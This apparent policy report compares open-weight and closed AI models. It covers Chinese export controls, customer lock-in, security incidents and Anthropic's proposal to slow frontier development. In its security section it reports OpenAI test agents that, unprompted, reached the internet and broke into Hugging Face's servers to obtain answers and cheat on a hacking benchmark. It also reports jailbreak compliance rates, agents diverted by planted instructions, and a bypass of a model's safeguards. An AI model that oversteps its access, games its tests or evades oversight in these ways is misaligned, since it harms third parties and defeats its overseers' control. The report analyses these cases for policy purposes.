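Licences also give developers leverage, and the terms are getting stricter. Moonshot lets people download, run and adapt Kimi K3 free for internal research or end-user products, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Large hosting businesses have to negotiate. ChinaTechNews' *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026) interprets this as part of a shift towards steady revenue. Goldman Sachs thinks other Chinese developers could charge cloud platforms for hosting their models. *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026) calls this "paid weights".

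Most users would pay these fees indirectly, through the price their host charges. A developer can't raise them far while other open models are nearly as good, because the host can offer those models instead. New terms apply to new versions, so a company that already has an older model can usually keep using it under the old licence.

Breaking a licence may be copyright infringement, according to Just Security. Seth Hays of the Center for European Policy Analysis wants governments to watch for Chinese developers who use licences to punish customers, and to agree on standard terms that prevent this. The risk of enforcement is greatest for a large foreign company with a public product and assets a court could reach, and small for a laboratory running a model in private, because the developer may never learn of a breach.

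Values that developers train into a model last as long as anyone uses it. When the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) announced its investigation in April, it cited federal tests in which Chinese models repeated official Chinese narratives far more often than American models did. Willison notes that Qwen 3 has built-in opinions about the status of Taiwan, and that even people who have the weights can't rule out subtler influence, because the training data is secret. Such opinions matter a great deal in a history tutor but hardly affect a summary of a complaint about a broken shower. They may also remain after someone adapts and renames the model. But they don't make it harder for users to switch to another model, and they give a government that discovers them another reason to switch.

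### Beijing's new hold on future models

The Chinese government has started to develop its own means of controlling future releases. In July 2026 its commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, with options that went as far as barring public release. In October the ministry proposed the export controls on 23 AI technologies. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS, 2026) interprets the proposal as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models, and considers what that would mean for countries that want control of their own AI.

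The draft would restrict a model that passes any of several thresholds, including $10^{26}$ or more arithmetic operations in training, two trillion or more weights, and a place in the world's top ten on a relevant ranking. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is over the size limit. Open-weight exports would still need a licence, though a quick one, and API access would need none. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* concludes that Beijing has kept API access, which preserves its leverage, and put a licence on open-weight exports, which give leverage away.

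One part already applies, requiring companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance and state their destination, end use and value. In *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), ChinaTalk found no precedent for this interim registration in earlier revisions of the list, and thinks Beijing is collecting data before deciding what to license. The public consultation ended on 15 November, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026).

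Commentators mostly agree that Beijing is not shutting off open models now. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it could do so. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* predicts both open and closed releases, since both serve the national interest.

The list that the ministry wants to extend has mainly covered technologies such as those for processing rare earths and making magnets. Extending it to AI models would give Beijing limited leverage by comparison. A car factory that stops receiving magnets has to stop production within weeks, but users can keep running model weights they already have. Withdrawing a published model would have no practical effect either, as Graham Webster notes in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. If Beijing blocked K3's successor, foreign users would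 keep K3 and fall behind slowly, with months to find a replacement. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, argues more broadly that each use of Chinese export controls pushes customers to find other suppliers. This should be especially true of models, since they are so easy to replace.

### Countries that build on foreign models

Most governments can't afford to build a frontier model, so they choose which foreign one to start from. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose their method, 17 started from scratch, 19 adapted an open-weight model and 4 did both. So 23 of the 40 depend to some extent on weights that someone else trained.

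Several Japanese models are built on Chinese ones. Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026, and its configuration files showed that it was based on DeepSeek V3. Homeland Security News Wire reports that Geniac, the government programme that helped fund it, also supported a model by the Japanese company Abeja that uses Qwen. DeepSeek can't take V3 back, but the V3 family dates from December 2024, so Rakuten's base was already ageing at launch. To keep up, Rakuten will need a newer base every year or two, and each time it can choose a different supplier if it is willing to repeat its Japanese training.

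Singapore's Sea-Lion programme built earlier versions of its models on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and later adopted Alibaba's Qwen. The change benefited Alibaba over its American competitors, but it also shows that a national programme can switch from one country's models to another's. The data and tests that Singapore developed for Southeast Asian languages work with any of these models.

In 2025, an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model that combined a Chinese base model, Qwen, with computing systems from the American chip company Cerebras. China can't stop anyone from running it, but the United Arab Emirates needs American permission to import large numbers of advanced chips. The United States therefore has more influence than China over the project's future.

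European advocates of technological independence are wary of both suppliers. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that uncritical adoption of Chinese open models would only replace one dependency with another. The Centre is right about updates and built-in values, but it understates how much the two dependencies differ in a dispute. A ministry running Qwen on its own servers keeps a working system, while one that rents a closed model may lose it the same day.

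Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that more and more countries want control over how AI is built, used and governed within their borders. If so, the features that would make them dependent on a platform in the long term also make it harder to sell. A supplier that promises customers they can easily leave may attract more of them, but it would have less power over them.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

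In June 2026 the United States imposed temporary export controls on Claude Fable 5 after someone found a way past its safeguards. The controls took the model offline for 18 days, giving customers of American AI a reason to consider switching. AI Central reported a surge in American companies' use of Chinese models.

The episode showed customers that access to a closed American model depends on Washington as well as on the company they pay. Anthropic had not raised its price or banned anyone, and customers could not keep the model by offering to pay more. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* argues that when legitimate foreign customers are blocked, they turn to competitors and tend to stay with them. It accepts limits on rivals and on AI with clear military uses.

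The American government has made a similar complaint as a customer. In February 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded the company from government contracts. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, interprets this as the government refusing to let a private company's usage policies govern national security work. He concludes that open weights suit governments best, because a vendor can't withdraw them.

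The lasting damage from the June controls seems to have been small. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the following quarter, so any customers who left must have returned or been replaced. But that total combines foreign and American customers, and AI Central's surge was among American companies, so it's unclear from either figure how a bank in Jakarta, for example, reacted. It's more likely that some customers now keep a second model ready. Once they have tested it and written the instructions for it, they can leave more quickly next time, which makes future price rises and bans riskier for the supplier.

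Foreign customers can't avoid this risk by choosing Chinese services. Beijing discussed limits on foreign access within weeks of the Fable 5 episode and published its draft rules in October. Running downloaded weights is the only option that prevents both governments from switching off the current model. But the June controls also had a safety purpose, and the same power to withdraw a faulty model makes hosted models unreliable to build on.

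### What would show lock-in

Customers may stay with a model simply because they think it is the best deal. Lock-in becomes visible only if they stay after a price rise, a ban or the arrival of a better rival makes the deal worse.

DeepSeek raised the prices of its flagship models in August 2026, but it remained so much cheaper than American models that its continued popularity is weak evidence of dependence. Charging for model weights would be a better test. If hosts had to pay for a new Kimi model and passed the fee on, users who could get an equally good open model for less would have a reason to switch. If those users still sent most of their traffic to Kimi after six months, DoorDash's estimate would be too optimistic for the market as a whole.

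The ban on DeepSeek in American civilian agencies is a small test of whether adoption creates lasting dependence. The order dates from 24 July 2026, so agencies will have had six months by late January 2027. Many requests for exceptions, or DeepSeek models remaining in other companies' tools, would be signs of lock-in. Cursor's move away from Kimi is a second test. If Cursor replaces Kimi within a few months and keeps its users, then supplying a Chinese base model gave Moonshot very little lasting power, even in a flagship product.

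Delays at Chinese laboratories may show whether users switch when a better rival appears. A source estimated that Kimi K4 could slip to mid-2027. If an American company published a stronger open model at a similar price before then, the share of Kimi users who switched to it would be a direct measure of lock-in. Router traffic would overstate that share, because router customers switch more readily than others.

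Company records would be more reliable. If Washington does require firms to disclose the Chinese models they use, researchers could see how long each model stays in a product after its price rises or a better one appears. If the disclosures also covered American models, researchers could compare the results with those for Claude and GPT, which may be just as easy or as hard for customers to leave.

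## Security and safety under each strategy

The risks of open weights come mostly from outsiders, because anyone can run a capable model unmonitored. When a few companies keep the strongest models closed, more of the risk is inside those companies, where a faulty test, a theft or one executive's decision can affect everyone else.

### What published weights make possible

Nobody can take back published weights, and attackers often don't have to remove the safeguards themselves. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports one company's argument that the model-sharing site Hugging Face has become a major distribution point for models with no safety layer. The company cited 22 million downloads in 30 days.

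Chinese models have also refused less to begin with. In an April 2026 letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee cited three sets of tests on DeepSeek's models. One set came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of CAISI, in September 2025. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's training. The American reference models complied with 8%. Researchers at Cisco had earlier tried 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek's original R1, which refused none. But Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, complied almost as often, while OpenAI's closed o1-preview did so about a quarter of the time. The gap probably depends more on how much safety training a developer does than on its nationality. DeepSeek has since released successors to all of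 its models in these tests.

Refusal rates matter less for open-weight models because an attacker can remove the refusals, including from American models. NIST also found that agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted to divert them from the user's task. Honest users have more reason to worry about this result, since a company whose assistant reads customers' emails faces the risk even if all its employees behave well.

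In the remaining tests, the security firm CrowdStrike found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the prompt mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, such as Tibet. A buyer who tried the model only on ordinary programming tasks would have missed this. The House committees similarly found in November that Chinese models can differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Uren calls this part of their report "a bit handwavy", because any AI system might contain risks that are hard to detect. CrowdStrike's result suggests the concern is more than theoretical, but Uren is right that the precautions are the same whoever made the model. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks that nobody has altered the model files.

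### The South Korean bank breaches

At the start of October 2026, seven South Korean financial companies, including three of the country's largest banks, reported that attackers had taken customers' data, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). The breaches exposed the names, incomes, loan limits and resident registration numbers of more than 67,000 people. The head of the financial regulator said there was no sign that the attackers had taken data they could use directly to make payments.

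Investigators of the cyberattacks on Korean banks found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese-language open-source tool that uses AI models to look for weaknesses in a network. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike identified the models. The attacker relied mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, but also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and the American closed model Grok 4.6, each in separate sessions of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. CrowdStrike thought the attacker was possibly a Chinese speaker who wanted money. Lim Jong-in, a security professor at Korea University, warned against assuming that China was behind the attacks, because anyone in the world can download and modify a weakly protected Chinese model (*How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, The Korea Times, 2026).

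The breaches are the clearest public case so far of criminals using capable open-weight models on a large scale. Lim thought human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on so many companies. President Lee Jae Myung said AI now lets people hack easily without specialised skills (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). If he is right, open weights mainly add danger from amateurs, since skilled spy agencies already had their own tools.

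But the case against open weights is weaker than the list of models suggests. The attacker also had a closed American model, and criminals resell access to commercial AI services on underground forums. The attacker got in through poorly protected systems that staff, contractors and loan agents used. If the attacker used DeepSeek's own service rather than a downloaded copy of its model, DeepSeek could have closed the account.

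### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

Keeping models closed did not prevent a serious security incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. According to OpenAI, the models gained access to the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions, and broke into its servers, without being told to, to get secret information that would let them cheat.

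OpenAI says its own security team discovered its agent's hack of Hugging Face. But people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the company did not notice the days-long hack at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had been training models for months while they could use what amounted to a shared message board, and that it found this out only because of the hack. A closed laboratory can watch its customers closely and still miss what its own models are doing before release, when they may have fewer restrictions.

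Hugging Face had already stopped the attack when OpenAI got in touch, but it had trouble investigating. Its engineers first sent the attack records to commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The engineers then analyzed the records with Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines. This also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before an incident happens.

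Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that attackers already use agents without respecting any guardrails, so defenders need the same capabilities, and that open models are the fastest way to give them to everyone. After OpenAI admitted responsibility, he said that no single company would solve AI safety by working in secret, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but its engineers' difficulty was real.

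Another possible remedy is trusted access. OpenAI responded by bringing Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme, which gives approved defenders use of its strongest models. This helps organisations that enrolled before an attack, but not a small company that discovers a breach without having enrolled. GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse the attack even though it was months behind the best closed models at hacking. Defenders may therefore get much of what they need from open models that are well behind the frontier, except when they want to find flaws before an attacker with a stronger model does.

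South Korea's regulators are considering looser rules on network separation, which keeps banks' internal systems apart from the internet, so that banks can use AI to defend themselves. A bank that ran an open model inside its own network might not need the looser rules.

### Theft and private power

Putting the best models in fewer places makes theft less likely but more damaging. Suppose spies have a one-in-ten chance each year of stealing any given laboratory's weights. If five independent laboratories are near the frontier, the chance that spies get at least one set is $1-0.9^5 \approx 41\%$. With one merged project it is 10%, and the project could also afford better security. But if the thieves succeeded, they would have the country's only frontier model, and nobody else outside the project would have a comparable one to use for testing or defence. The threat itself is not much disputed.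 *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that the disagreement at a June 2026 congressional hearing was mostly over how to respond, with some witnesses cautioning against broad anti-China measures.

Concentration also lets a few executives make decisions that governments would normally make. At another June hearing, transcribed by Hendrix (2026) in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, Representative Andy Ogles noted that the most advanced model had gone to roughly 50 large companies because its developer, Anthropic, thought it too dangerous for the public. Even if Anthropic chose those companies well, a small lender like Yegaram Savings Bank, one of the seven in the Korean breaches, is unlikely to be among them.

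Government control could limit this power or transfer it to the government. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared frontier models to aircraft. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) explains that Amodei would require outside testing of any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The government could block a model that failed, but only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. Amodei also wanted safeguards against political favouritism, which seems prudent, since a government that can block releases can also reward friendly companies.

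### Amodei's plan to slow down

In May, Anthropic argued that a large American lead would leave time to be careful. On 12 September, its chief executive asked the industry to start using that time for that purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of badly behaved agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

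He wants companies to improve capabilities more slowly, without stopping training, and to spend the time on testing and alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend). He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

| Step | What it involves | Progress by early December 2026 |
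|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside testers get desks, badges and employee-like access to check what a laboratory does | Anthropic has started and OpenAI has committed to it |
| Coordination among democracies | Companies agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle | A voluntary accord at the White House, but no agreed limits |
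| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones that each side can verify | The United States and China are setting up a hotline for reporting incidents |

Under the plan, American companies should not slow down alone while Chinese laboratories are free to advance, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei therefore repeats Anthropic's requests on chips and distillation. He thinks a wider American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits. The first agreements would be narrow, such as testing powerful models before release and banning AI help with biological weapons. A mutual speed limit on recursive self-improvement might come later.

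If a dangerous botnet is 6 to 12 months away, a lead that grows over three to five years will come too late. Only the evaluators and an agreement among American companies could help in time, and such an agreement may need the antitrust exemption that Amodei has asked for.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes putting the plan into law. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also regulate how fast frontier AI advances and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. States could impose stricter rules in most areas. Amodei still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian countries might then build advanced AI first.

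### Washington, Beijing and the critics

President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He said officials could "put guardrails" on AI but added that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. He then wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, in posts quoted in Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'*. Vice President JD Vance was more measured and acknowledged that the risks need consideration, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*.

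On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent board committee, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* points out that nobody can enforce these promises in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The outside audit overlaps with Amodei's first step, but none of the four promises would slow anyone down. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged safety legislation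 unlikely before a major incident.

China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and asked for open and inclusive development. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold China back with technological barriers and shut it out of AI governance. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) reports that Chinese experts quoted by the Global Times said Americans who want to slow AI and Americans who don't both aim to contain China. Sputnik and the Global Times are both state media, but the complaint has some basis, because Amodei does want to keep China behind. A Chinese official has little reason to accept limits that would make an American lead permanent. The incident hotline is easier to agree on because it doesn't require either side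 to fall behind.

Some American critics think the condition defeats the plan. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks how Beijing would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and sees a contradiction in warning that AI might escape human control while treating a lead in building it as protection. If Beijing responds to tighter controls by spending more and testing less, the United States will have a bigger lead to protect and less time to use it.

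Mowshowitz makes a similar objection about companies. Anthropic says it wants a "race to the top", in which a leading company's good safety practices spread to its competitors. He replies that racing to build superintelligence for this purpose makes others race too, and that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei partly concedes this. He says the approach still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz also thinks the United States has a larger real lead than Amodei allows, so it could be more cautious. He reports that the laboratories have not given embedded evaluators all the access they promised, because they also want to protect their intellectual property.

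### How much time a lead can buy

A little arithmetic helps to judge Amodei's condition. Let the American lead be $L$ months, and suppose American companies slow to a fraction $s$ of their normal speed while Chinese companies keep theirs. China catches up after

$$t = \frac{L}{1-s}$$

months. Over that time the Americans fall $(1-s)\,t = L$ months behind their original schedule. With a six-month lead, working at half speed lets China catch up in a year, and working at three-quarters speed lets it catch up in two. In both cases the Americans gain six months in total. A country that slows down alone can therefore gain no more time than its lead. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, while most measurements put the lead at four to eight months. Anthropic's forecast of a 12- to 24-month lead by 2028, if Washington tightens its controls, would be just enough.

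The calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep their pace if American developers slowed down. They might not, because they learn from American research and distil American models. If the House committees are right that much of China's progress depends on American capabilities, slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, and the American lead would last longer. People who think Chinese developers mostly copy should therefore worry less about slowing down than people who think they innovate. Trump and many others in Washington believe both that China copies American AI and that the United States cannot risk slowing down, but the first belief weakens the case for the second.

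### How companies used their leads in 2026

The best test of the safety argument is what the leading companies did when they were ahead. The strongest example supporting the argument is the head start Anthropic gave defenders with Mythos Preview.

OpenAI's record is mixed. In the week after it admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Sam Altman was in Washington pressing for a quick release of the model involved. OpenAI then slowed down several times. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It also stopped work on Astra, a model not involved in the attack, after Astra crossed a "critical threshold" in hacking ability, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most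 capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. This was two months after the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI's first repairs had not been enough.

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says it now runs frontier training without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

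The August and September pauses lasted 25 days in total. Even if they had delayed all of OpenAI's work, which they did not, they would have used up a tenth to a fifth of a lead of four to eight months. Google released four Gemini 4 models that autumn, so the industry hardly slowed. Companies used most of their lead to move faster, and most of the known pauses came after something had gone wrong.

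The pauses also suggest that a company can be cautious without being far ahead. OpenAI stopped training and cancelled a release while Anthropic was earning more and Google was catching up. Those decisions seem to have depended on a serious incident and tests that the company was willing to act on. A larger national lead might make such decisions easier, but it would not force a company to make them.

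### Releasing models in stages

Staged release is a compromise between publishing a model's weights and keeping the model closed. The developer gives a new model first to government testers and to organisations that maintain important software, then to paying customers, and publishes the weights last or not at all. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary version of the first stage, with classified tests of hacking ability and early government access to frontier models.

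How long each stage of a staged release should last depends mainly on how soon rivals can match the model. Once attackers can download an equally strong model, holding back the original protects nobody. Staging also helps only the organisations that get early access, so a government that wanted to protect savings banks would have to give early access to them or to the companies that write their software.

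Another compromise is to let developers publish weights only for models below some threshold of danger. A limit on training compute is easy to write into law, but it becomes outdated. At RAND's halving rate, after about 27 months a developer can use $10^{25}$ operations to reach the ability that once took $10^{26}$. A fixed limit would then let through models it was meant to stop. Tests of what a model can do avoid this problem, as long as testers first remove the safeguards, as an attacker would.

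A threshold could also be relative, allowing any model no more dangerous than the best open model already available. Each release would then add little risk, and the open models Hugging Face and its engineers relied on would remain legal. But the best open models are now Chinese, so Chinese developers would in effect set the American limit. If Washington chose a stricter limit, American developers would stay below it while Chinese developers published stronger models.

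Only an agreement with Beijing would solve this, and the Chinese government has begun to create the means to carry one out. Its October draft would require licences to export the largest models. Such an agreement would be easier to check than a pause in training, which a government could break in secret, because either side could download and test the other's published models. A violation could not be undone, but the other government would know about it within days.
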